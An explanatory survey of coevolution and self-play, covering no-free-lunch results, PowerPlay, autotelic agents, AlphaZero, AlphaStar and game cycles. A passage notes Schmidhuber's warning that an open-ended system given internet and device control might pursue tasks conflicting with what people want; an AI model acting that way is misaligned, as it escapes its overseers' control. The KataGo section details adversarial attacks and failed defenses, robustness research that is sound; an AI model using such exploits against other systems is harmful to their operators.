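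Local and global progress differ in the same way in the study of robot predators and prey. A record of past contests is enough to measure local progress, but global progress, like a champion's score, depends on opponents the population has never met.

### Classifying coevolution by the solution sought

A worst-case guarantee is only one goal people have when they evolve strategies against each other. Service's thesis lists several *solution concepts*, or definitions of what counts as a solution.

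| Solution concept | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|
| Maximin | A strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, as in the 2005 proof |
| Expected utility | A strategy with the highest average payoff over randomly chosen tests |
| Best on all tests | A strategy that does at least as well as every other on every test |
| Pareto-optimal set | All strategies that no other strategy *dominates*, by doing at least as well on every test and better on one |
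| Nash equilibrium | A strategy for each player, possibly with random choices, such that no player gains by changing alone |
| Cooperative | The combination of parts with the highest joint payoff |

The cooperative case is closest to ordinary search. Trying a combination of parts immediately reveals its payoff, and no opponent can reply in a way that lowers it.

In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) proposed asking whether free lunches exist for each solution concept separately. Their framework ranks candidate solutions by a "weak preference relation", in which one candidate ranks above another if, for every set of rivals and tests in which the second counts as a solution, there is a larger set in which the first does. Service's thesis defines a solution concept as having no free lunches if, for any two algorithms, the games can be matched one to one so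 that the first algorithm's result on each game ranks the same as the second's result on the matching game. Both algorithms then have the same average on any measure based on the ranking.

The ranking allows comparisons between very different kinds of solution, but it loses some detail. Service notes that under maximin, a candidate that ranks above another always has a higher worst-case payoff, but a candidate with a higher worst-case payoff does not always rank higher. The framework can therefore miss a difference that Wolpert and Macready's measure would show.

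In 2008, Service and Tauritz said it was an open question which kinds of coevolution have free lunches, and added one new example. The next year, in *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* (2009), they proved that searches for a Pareto-optimal set have them too. Traditional multi-objective methods measure each candidate on every objective. Pareto coevolution allows a program to check one objective at a time, and Service and Tauritz constructed an algorithm that does better on average in this setting than every traditional method. If one candidate wins on one objective and a rival wins on another, neither dominates, so the program can skip the rest.

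### How much one training game reveals

Wolpert and Macready attribute the free lunch to the fact that a uniform average over payoff functions is not a uniform average over worst-case payoffs. In the 16-function example, nine functions have a worst case of 1/2 for both moves and only one has a worst case of 1 for both. This can't be the whole explanation, because Igel and Toussaint showed that all searches perform equally well on average whenever reshuffled versions of a function are equally likely, and the worst cases (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2) are equally common, with three functions each.

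Ewert and Marks, writing in an intelligent-design journal, point out that a training game in self-play reveals only one of the several payoffs that determine a move's worst case. They prove that the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again if a single query revealed a move's payoffs against every reply. Each move would then be a point whose single value is a list of payoffs, and all lists would be equally likely. In the 16-function example, a program would learn equally much on average whichever move it queried first. The free lunch therefore comes from choosing well among queries that each reveal only some of a move's payoffs.

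They also prove that no self-play algorithm can do better than a matching algorithm that makes the same number of full queries. Averaged uniformly over games, Q full queries multiply the chance of finding a rare solution by at most about Q. If there is one solution among a trillion candidates, a million training games still leave the chance at about one in a million. Ewert and Marks conclude that coevolution cannot solve very large problems without using information about the problem. Their proof supports this for games drawn uniformly at random but, like the original theorem, leaves the question open for games with more structure. They accept that coevolution is useful in practice and that some versions work better than others.

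### A fixed goal and a limited gain

The 2005 proof weakens the argument that a program gains nothing on average by rewriting its search rule. In self-play with ten replies, a program raises its average from 0.100 to 0.123 by switching from testing every move once to testing one move fully.

A program can't keep raising its average by rewriting its search rule. Wolpert and Macready note that even better rules can be found by calculating which training game is most useful after each result. But for a given number of training games there is a best procedure, and once a program uses it, no further rewrite can raise the average. More training games help only until the program has played all l² pairs. By then it has recorded every payoff and can pick the best move regardless of the order of play, so all the search rules tie again.

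The program chooses its training games but not its goal, which is always the best guaranteed payoff in a fixed game. The distribution of games is also fixed, since every payoff function is equally likely whatever the program does. The training opponents don't need to improve either. To test a move fully, the program goes through the list of replies, without the escalating difficulty usually associated with self-play.

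Having opponents that improve can matter far more in a particular game than it does in these averages. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, studied Reciprocal LeadingOnes, a game of n rounds. In each round, a challenger moves to one of two positions and a responder has to answer. A correct answer keeps the responder in the winning role, while a wrong one swaps the roles. A perfect player needs the right answer at all 2n positions, though a single game visits at most half of them.

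Benford and Lehre proved that a suitably tuned algorithm whose players compete against each other is very likely to find a perfect strategy within a number of games at most proportional to n² log³ n. Any evolutionary algorithm that tests its players only against uniformly random opponents almost certainly needs exponentially many games. Stronger opponents exploit early mistakes, but a random opponent answers wrongly half the time and soon loses any advantage it receives. An early mistake against a random opponent therefore almost never changes the result, so the algorithm has little evidence for correcting it.

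This is a much larger advantage than 37%, but it applies to one game that Benford and Lehre designed to be hard for coevolution, and they note that self-play algorithms are not provably efficient in general. More self-play also cannot improve a player's result once it has the right answer at all 2n positions, because it then wins as responder against every opponent.

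## PowerPlay, a formal scheme for inventing and solving new problems

A self-play program has nothing left to learn once it plays its game perfectly, because the game never changes. In *POWERPLAY*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2011) described an algorithm that invents its own problems. It looks for a problem it cannot yet solve and a change to itself that would let it solve that problem, adopts the first such pair it finds, and then searches again. Schmidhuber compares this to the play of babies, who seem to invent little tasks and get bored with each one as soon as they learn it.

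### The algorithm

PowerPlay has a *solver*, the program that attempts tasks, and a list of the tasks the solver has learned. The solver can be ordinary software or a neural network. Each task consists of an input that identifies it and a procedure that decides whether the solver has succeeded. A task can also limit the solver's size or running time. Because PowerPlay also writes the procedure, it can choose its own goals.

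Write s₀ for the initial solver, and Tᵢ and sᵢ for the task and the solver that PowerPlay adopts in round i. Each round has five steps:

1. A search algorithm picks a candidate program p and runs it for a limited time.
2. The program p writes a task T. Schmidhuber calls this *task invention*.
3. It writes q, a modified copy of the current solver sᵢ₋₁. This is *solver modification*.
4. It tries to show that sᵢ₋₁ cannot solve T, and that q can solve both T and every earlier task. This is *correctness demonstration*.
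5. If p succeeds, T becomes Tᵢ, q becomes sᵢ and the next round begins. If not, the search undoes whatever p did and tries another program.

Schmidhuber points out that searching for a task and its solution together can be much faster than searching for a solution alone, even though there are more combinations to try, because the task can be chosen for its easy solution.

Because of the limits on size and time, an improvement to an old skill can count as a new task. If the solver needs 100 steps to sort a certain list, sorting it in 90 steps is a task it currently fails. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving, since PowerPlay could otherwise keep adding the same task with limits of 99 steps, 98 steps and so on.

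### Three rounds with a toy solver

Suppose the solver receives a whole number x and answers with a whole number. It starts with one instruction, "answer 0". The table lists the proposals in the order the search reaches them.

| Round | Proposed task | Proposed change | Does the old solver fail the task? | Does the new solver pass every task? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given 1, answer 1 | Replace the instruction with "answer x" | Yes, it answers 0 | Yes | Accepted |
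| 2 | Given 5, answer 5 | None | No, it answers 5 | Yes | Rejected |
| 2 | Given 2, answer 4 | Replace the instruction with "answer x + 2" | Yes, it answers 2 | No, given 1 it answers 3 | Rejected |
| 2 | Given 2, answer 4 | Add "if x is 2, answer 4" | Yes, it answers 2 | Yes | Accepted |
| 3 | Given 2, answer 4, using one instruction | Replace both instructions with "answer x × x" | Yes, it has two instructions | Yes | Accepted |

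The first proposal in round 2 fails because the solver can already do the task, even though it has never practiced on 5. The second solves its task but breaks the skill from round 1. The third avoids this by adding an exception for 2. In round 3, PowerPlay compresses the solver by replacing the old rule and its exception with a single rule.

The compression also changes the solver's answer for the input 3, from 3 after round 2 to 9 after round 3. PowerPlay allows this because "given 3, answer 3" was never on the list. It also provides no way to judge which answer is better, because it generates all the tasks itself.

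### How the search orders its candidates

In one version of the algorithm, each candidate program p has a probability P(p) that is lower for longer programs, such as 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits. The search sets a time limit t and runs each program for at most P(p) · t steps. If no program succeeds, it doubles t and tries again. Because the probabilities add up to no more than 1, each pass takes at most t steps in total.

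When t is 1,024, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. If both need 50 steps, the 4-bit program succeeds in this pass, while the 10-bit program doesn't succeed until t reaches 65,536. The steps cover inventing the task, changing the solver and demonstrating correctness, so the search favors pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. Schmidhuber's "simplest" unsolved problem is the simplest by this measure, though a person might find it difficult or pointless.

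PowerPlay stores its successful programs, and later programs can read and reuse them. Finding a long solution can therefore take little computation if most of it is already stored.

### What counts as demonstrating correctness

The most direct way to show that a new solver is correct is to run it on every task on the list, which takes longer as the list grows. PowerPlay can save time by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects only parts that three old tasks use, PowerPlay needs to retest only those three. It can also freeze every part that an old task uses and solve new tasks only by adding parts. If each task's label always calls up the same frozen part, the old tasks remain solvable without any testing. The most general method is to search for a formal proof that the new solver handles the whole list, using axioms that describe the solver.

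Retesting the solver on old tasks is harder in the real world, which may have changed since the solver learned them. Schmidhuber therefore has PowerPlay replay the recorded inputs and check that the solver responds with the same actions as before. A solver that passes has kept its old behavior, but that behavior may no longer achieve the goal. Schmidhuber treats reaching the same goal in a changed environment as a different task.

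He also describes a looser version, Variant II, which accepts a change if it reduces a total cost by more than some minimum. One possible cost is

Cost = L(s) + α · Σ [t(T) − r(T)],

where L(s) is the solver's length, t(T) is the time it takes on task T, r(T) is a reward for solving T, and α sets the weight of time against length. The sum runs over all tasks so far. This variant can forget an old skill if it gains enough elsewhere.

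### The first experiments

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried the scheme on two neural networks. The first network labels points in a square as 0 or 1. Each candidate program is a string of bits. If the first bit is 0, the task is to simplify the network by shrinking its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. If the first bit is 1, the rest of the string picks a point, and the task is to flip that point's current label. The network then trains on the new point and all the earlier ones, and PowerPlay accepts the task if the network labels every point correctly. About half the search time goes to simplification, because its code is only one bit long.

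Early on, the network separated the two labels with a straight line. As it learned more points, the boundary became more curved, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as a new developmental stage. The network was fitting an increasingly complex pattern, but PowerPlay had made that pattern by reversing the network's own answers, so no outside fact determined which label was correct.

The second network views a photograph of the Swiss city of Lugano through a movable window, 81 pixels wide and sharpest at the center. To invent a task, PowerPlay picks a set of numbers as the task's label and checks whether the network stops within a time limit when given them. If it doesn't, PowerPlay changes a few weights at random until it does. The state of three designated neurons when the network stops becomes the goal for that label. The network must still reach the saved state for every earlier label.

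In eight hours on an ordinary computer, this network learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills for moving the window around the photograph in sequences of up to 27 steps. The other 273 were compressions, and old skills tended to need less computation over time. These figures come from a single run, but Srivastava and colleagues report consistent results from many other runs.

The network also reused much of what it had learned. It had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task, but learning a new skill changed an average of 2.9 weights, even though the search tried changing from one to 15 at a time. Small changes tend to affect fewer old tasks, so PowerPlay can check them faster and usually finds them first. Schmidhuber had predicted this effect from the way the search counts the resources it uses.

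Srivastava and colleagues did not give either network any outside tasks. They left it to future work to test whether a system that has run PowerPlay for a while learns users' tasks faster than one that hasn't. The experiments show that PowerPlay can build a long list of skills without forgetting them, but provide no evidence that the skills are useful for anything else.

### What PowerPlay guarantees

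In the strict version of PowerPlay, the list of solved tasks never shrinks, and each new solver can do something that the previous one could not. This follows from the rule for accepting a pair. It holds for every kind of task and needs no assumption about the distribution of problems.

The guarantee covers only tasks on the list, which need not be useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that people can design external tasks for which the solutions to self-made tasks don't help and may even slow the search for a solution. He suggests adding some external tasks to steer the system in a useful direction. He also warns against running a general version on the internet with control over physical devices, because the tasks it invents would be hard to predict and might conflict with what people want.

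The tasks also don't have to get harder by any outside standard. PowerPlay always takes the available pair that takes the least computation to find, and Schmidhuber notes that a supply of easy tasks can keep it from learning hard ones, at least for a time. He expects new tasks to become harder to find as the solver improves. But a task can be hard to find just because almost any change to a solver with many skills breaks one of them.

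Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay with a procedure from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful and consistent set of axioms leaves some true statement unproved. Mathematicians can add that statement as an axiom, which strengthens the theory without losing any theorems, and then repeat the process. The comparison shows why the guarantee is weak, since a theory can grow this way for a long time without proving the theorem that somebody wanted.

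### Trivial tasks

If the solver has unlimited storage, PowerPlay can add one entry to a lookup table in each round: given 1, answer 7; given 2, answer 4; given 3, answer 9. The old solver fails each new task because it lacks that entry, while the new solver passes it and all earlier tasks because the old entries haven't changed. Every round satisfies the rules, so the list can grow forever, although the solver learns only a table of arbitrary pairs.

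Schmidhuber raises this objection himself and replies that a real solver eventually runs out of storage, so PowerPlay must then compress old solutions so that one piece of code serves several tasks. He expects compression to begin much earlier in many solvers, because tasks that reuse existing code will often be easier to find than tasks that need new code. He also argues that a general solver can soon solve many easy tasks it has never practiced, which makes those tasks inadmissible.

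The last argument works for easy tasks that follow a common rule. For example, once the solver has learned to copy any input, copying another one no longer counts as new. But no rule predicts the next entry in a table of arbitrary pairs. The first experiment had a way to generate such tasks, since the network always fails when the right answer is the opposite of its output.

Limited storage doesn't guarantee general skills either. A solver full of random pairs has little to compress, so PowerPlay may find no further task it can add. The search is biased toward tasks with short descriptions, which makes a solver full of random pairs less likely. How much this helps depends on the solver and on how the programs are written, and Schmidhuber says experiments are needed to find out.

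Limited storage ensures that the list ends. Under the strict rules, the same solver can never appear twice, because each later solver can do at least one task that the earlier one failed. A solver with 20 bits of storage has 2²⁰ possible forms, so PowerPlay can make at most 1,048,575 changes to it, including compressions. For a modern computer, this limit is too large to matter in practice, but inventing tasks does not remove it.

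### Rewarding compression progress

A few years before PowerPlay, Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed a different way to motivate a learner that has no tasks from outside. The agent records everything it observes and does, and a compressor tries to encode this history in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward, which in the simplest case is

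reward = C(old, h) − C(new, h).

Here h is the history so far, and C is the number of bits that the old or new compressor needs to encode it.

For example, suppose a camera records a light switching on and off 1,000 times. If the compressor needs 1,000 bits before it learns the pattern and only 50 afterward, the agent's reward is 950. Watching the light longer gives almost no reward, because the compressor has already learned the pattern. An agent in a dark room gets no reward for the same reason. Random static also gives no reward, because it never becomes compressible.

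The formula tests both compressors on the same history, so it rewards learning, not switching to easier data. The learner that switched to one-digit sums, for example, would get no reward for doing so.

An agent seeking compression progress doesn't represent separate goals. It always aims for a shorter encoding of its history and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most progress. PowerPlay writes down each goal with its own test, and "rewards" a goal only by accepting the first one that passes. Schmidhuber lists drawbacks of both approaches. PowerPlay takes the nearest gain, while the agent seeking compression progress can plan for large gains later. But the theoretically best versions of that agent need far too much computation, and earlier practical ones had no built-in protection against forgetting.

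### Agents that sample their own goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that practice goals they choose themselves. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". The paper defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description, such as the coordinates of a place in a maze, and R is a function that measures progress towards it.

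The agent observes its situation, samples a goal, tries to reach it and uses R to compute its own reward. It then updates its behavior and, in more advanced systems, how it represents and chooses goals. It can also learn from a failed attempt by treating the state it reached as if it had been the goal.

R rewards the agent for reaching a goal, but a separate rule selects the goals it practices. This rule may favor goals of intermediate difficulty, goals unlike those the agent has tried before, or goals on which its success rate is changing. One method in the survey scores a goal as (1 − success rate) × learning progress, where learning progress is the size of the recent change in success rate. The numbers below illustrate this score.

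| Goal | Success rate | Learning progress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Press a button | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Guess a coin flip | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chose goals only for their intermediate difficulty would practice guessing coin flips, though it could never improve. An agent that chooses goals by learning progress avoids this problem. It also returns to goals it is forgetting, because learning progress counts falls in success as well as rises. Strict PowerPlay instead rejects any change that would make the agent forget.

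Colas and colleagues note that engineers usually define the possible goals and the functions that measure progress, so most of the agents in the survey only choose which goal to practice next. A few systems also learn their own measures of progress, which makes them closer to PowerPlay, which can write new criteria.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, define the problem such agents face without saying how to solve it. They call a process open-ended if, at any moment, it will later produce something an observer considers new, and a learning problem open-ended if its goals come from such a process. Each goal again comes with a reward function, but the definition includes no reward for choosing one goal over another.

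Trivial tasks satisfy this definition too. Sigaud and colleagues give the examples of counting to ever larger numbers and traveling at speeds ever closer to a maximum. They propose using more demanding observers or requiring new kinds of goals, but recognize that these new kinds could also be trivial. They also note that their definition doesn't require the agent to get better at reaching its goals.

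Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that rewarding learning progress does not solve the problem either, because an agent could go on forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. They argue that simple formulas for what is interesting keep failing like this, so they instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting.

They tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent had 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. The system favored tasks with high learning progress but reduced the weight of a task to a thousandth if the language model labeled it boring. This agent outperformed one that sampled tasks uniformly and one that used learning progress alone. People set the standard for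 what was interesting by choosing the 15 tasks and writing the text used to train the language model.

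## AlphaZero and game self-play under a fixed win condition

The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a program learning the game doesn't need to write its own tests of success, as PowerPlay can, or rely on a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, as the agents in Crafter did. The positions and opponents it faces can keep changing under the same win condition.

The best-known programs of this kind came from the AI company DeepMind, which announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 (DeepMind, 2017). Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of human games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten a human champion. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more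 general program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability p(a) for each legal move a and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. The network's weights start out random, so its first estimates are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines many possible continuations. The search favors moves that it has rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to promising positions so far. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π(a), which are usually better than the network's own because the search has looked ahead.

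The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term trains the value to match the actual result, and the second trains the move probabilities to match those of the search. The third term penalizes large weights.

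For example, suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search makes 20%, 75% and 5% of its visits to them. The second term is then 1.12. Its minimum is 0.69, which it would reach if the network matched the search exactly. If the network estimates the position's value at 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

David Wu, who developed the later Go program KataGo, describes this as a feedback loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network plays better with search than alone. It learns to predict that stronger player, and the next search then starts from a better network.

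AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with its best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

### Training scale and match results

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. It used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in under two. Each finished copy then played 100 games at one minute per move.

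| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

DeepMind had trained another AlphaGo Zero for far longer than the one AlphaZero played in Go, so AlphaZero did not face the strongest available opponent. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

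DeepMind (2018) later reported a longer chess match, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. It also won matches that started from common human openings and matches against a newer version of Stockfish. Training for these matches took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, according to DeepMind.

### Where the curriculum comes from

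AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without a list of exercises in order of difficulty. At first both sides moved at random, so a player could win by capturing an undefended queen. Once the network learned to protect its queen, both sides did so, and smaller advantages decided the games. During training, AlphaZero came to play all 12 of the most common human chess openings, although it had never seen a human game.

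AlphaZero's score against itself stays near 50%, like that of the learner that set itself longer and longer sums. Silver and colleagues could therefore measure its progress only by having it play other programs, in matches that were not part of its training. The training was a closed loop in which AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game, produced its own tasks, and scored them by those rules.

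### Why the target stays fixed

Chess, shogi and Go are two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff to strategy x against strategy y. As in the 2005 proof, the worst case for x is its lowest payoff over all y. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if players may choose their moves at random,

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

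The left side is the best result a player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest result to which an opponent can limit that player. Because the two are equal, a player who maximizes their guaranteed result cannot expect more than that against an opponent who also plays perfectly. This shared value depends only on the rules, so training does not change it. Most experts believe that the value for chess is a draw.

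Other kinds of games may have no such target. Two drivers who approach each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A driver who has practiced only with copies that keep left has learned a good strategy, but it fails in a country where people keep right.

Even in a zero-sum game, self-play trains a player to beat versions of itself, not directly to achieve the best worst-case result. This is enough if the game is *transitive*, meaning that a player who beats a second player also beats everyone the second player beats. Otherwise, a program can keep beating its previous version without getting any closer to the best worst-case result.

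### A cycle in rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a program always plays one move, and each new version learns to beat the one before. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Version | Move | Against the previous version | Average against a random player | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each new version wins every game against the last, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test. But version 4 is the same as version 1. The program never finds the best strategy, which is to play each move a third of the time and guarantees an average score of 0.

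Keeping the old versions improves the collection as a whole, though not the newest version. Suppose each new version instead plays the move that does best on average against all earlier versions, and changes its move whenever two are equally good. Of the first 15 versions, four then play rock, five play paper and six play scissors. Against a version picked at random from these 15, the best possible opponent gains only 1/15 of a point per game. The newest version is no better than before, since it plays scissors and loses every game to rock.

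### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. No single strategy is best. *AlphaStar* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) describes the DeepMind program of the same name, which in December 2018 became the first to beat a professional player at the game. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, AlphaStar began by imitating human players. It then trained as a population of agents that played each other, which DeepMind called a league.

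The agents had different aims, which the system changed as training went on. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, another a set of rivals, and a third might be rewarded for building extra units of a certain type. An agent that specializes in beating one rival may be weak against everyone else, but it forces that rival to fix a weakness. These aims gave individual agents new criteria of success, but the criterion for the league as a whole was still winning at StarCraft.

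DeepMind built the final AlphaStar as a mixture of agents from the league, rather than using only the newest one, and weighted them so that opponents could exploit the mixture as little as possible. In rock, paper, scissors, the same procedure would give all three moves equal weight. The guarantee covers only strategies in the league, not those that no agent has tried.

### Which games contain cycles

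*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that cycles exist in almost any game that lasts more than a few moves. For example, three Go players could play rock, paper, scissors by identifying themselves through where they place their first stones. "Rock" would then resign to "paper", "paper" to "scissors", and "scissors" to "rock".

The general theorem is based on how much information the players can exchange through their moves while either can still win or lose. If each can send n bits, then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), the game contains a set of strategies with that pattern. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on one half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats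 the one before.

Most of these strategies are weak, and no person would play them. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many more ways to be mediocre than to play perfectly or lose every game.

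The width affects how many old opponents a learner needs to keep. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beat the other three, a learner that had to beat only its latest version might still cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. If it had to beat both of its last two versions, it would have to switch to dynamite. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general result for games whose strategies fall into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. In these games, a population as large as the widest layer it must cross is enough to guarantee progress.

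They also tested the idea on nine real games, using samples of about 1,000 players for most of them. Small populations cycled between strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all experiments. Some games that theorists invented lack the spinning-top shape. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) lists rock, paper, scissors and Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, among these exceptions. In Blotto, stronger play requires mixing more strategies.

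### The programs that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a weak player can beat a superhuman Go program, though such a program should rarely lose to one if cycles shrink as skill increases. They attacked KataGo, Wu's program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

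Their attacker, or *adversary*, trained only against frozen copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo, then played later ones, and then ones that searched more. So it had a curriculum too, although its opponents did not adapt to it.

The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, and a simple rule stopped it. A second adversary used a better method. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

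The table gives this second adversary's results. Each *visit* is one step of KataGo's search, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but at 10 million visits it still loses most games, and each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

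Human amateurs beat the adversary, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the adversary beats KataGo, which makes a cycle of three. In a game with strict layers, all three would have to be in the same layer. Go may still be shaped like a spinning top overall, but KataGo is part of a cycle despite its high skill.

Humans can also exploit this weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the method to beat several other top programs.

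### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from hand-picked ring positions. These games made up only 0.08% of its self-play games, but the original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against one of the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary used a slightly different version of the attack and won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

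*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's own defense, after another year or more of training with a growing set of ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how the original network processes the board. New adversaries beat all three defenses.

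| Defense | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
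| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. The defenses made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research, reports a 27% win rate for attacks on the December 2023 network when that network used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits.

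The nine-round experiment is the closest to an arms race. Each defender learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and generally still beat the earlier ones. This is historical progress in the sense used in the study of robot predators and prey, but not global progress, because an adversary that had never met the first eight defenders could be trained to beat the last one with less than 5% of the computation used to train that defender.

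Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, since changing the network did not help. They did not test this by training a Go program without self-play. They suggest that training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar, might find such attacks automatically, and that faster methods of finding attacks would also help. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

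In his interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, thanks to the added examples. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how much room each group has, which makes too many combinations to cover by hand. People usually understand the idea after a few examples.

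### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Self-play gives a program the most practice on the positions that its own players tend to reach. Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000, and the program misjudges every ring. Fixing the mistake would change the results of almost no training games, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent that can force a ring in every game can win every game, even though the error barely affects the program's average performance in self-play.

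A copy of the program is also a poor opponent for finding this error, because to set the trap it would have to play toward a position that it wrongly evaluates as losing. AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities to explore more widely, but building a large ring takes many coordinated moves, and occasional random moves are unlikely to produce one.

The rules of Go scored every one of these games correctly, so they were not the problem. The training did not fully meet the second of Schaul's two requirements, experience that covers enough of what the observer cares about. People supplied some of the missing experience by adding ring positions, which changed the distribution of training tasks but not the win condition.

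Researchers can also search for such positions directly. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations in which a trained player makes mistakes. Unlike the attack on KataGo, it doesn't require training an adversary.

Adding variety during training can also save time. In experiments by Benford and Lehre, slightly encouraging random moves cut the average number of games needed to find perfect play at tic-tac-toe from 648,000 to 313,000. It also sped up learning in all five other games they tried.

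### Language models that evolve opponents

In the programming game Core War, two or more programs, called warriors, share one simulated computer memory, and each is written to make the others crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The simulator determines which warrior wins, so the win condition is as fixed as in chess.

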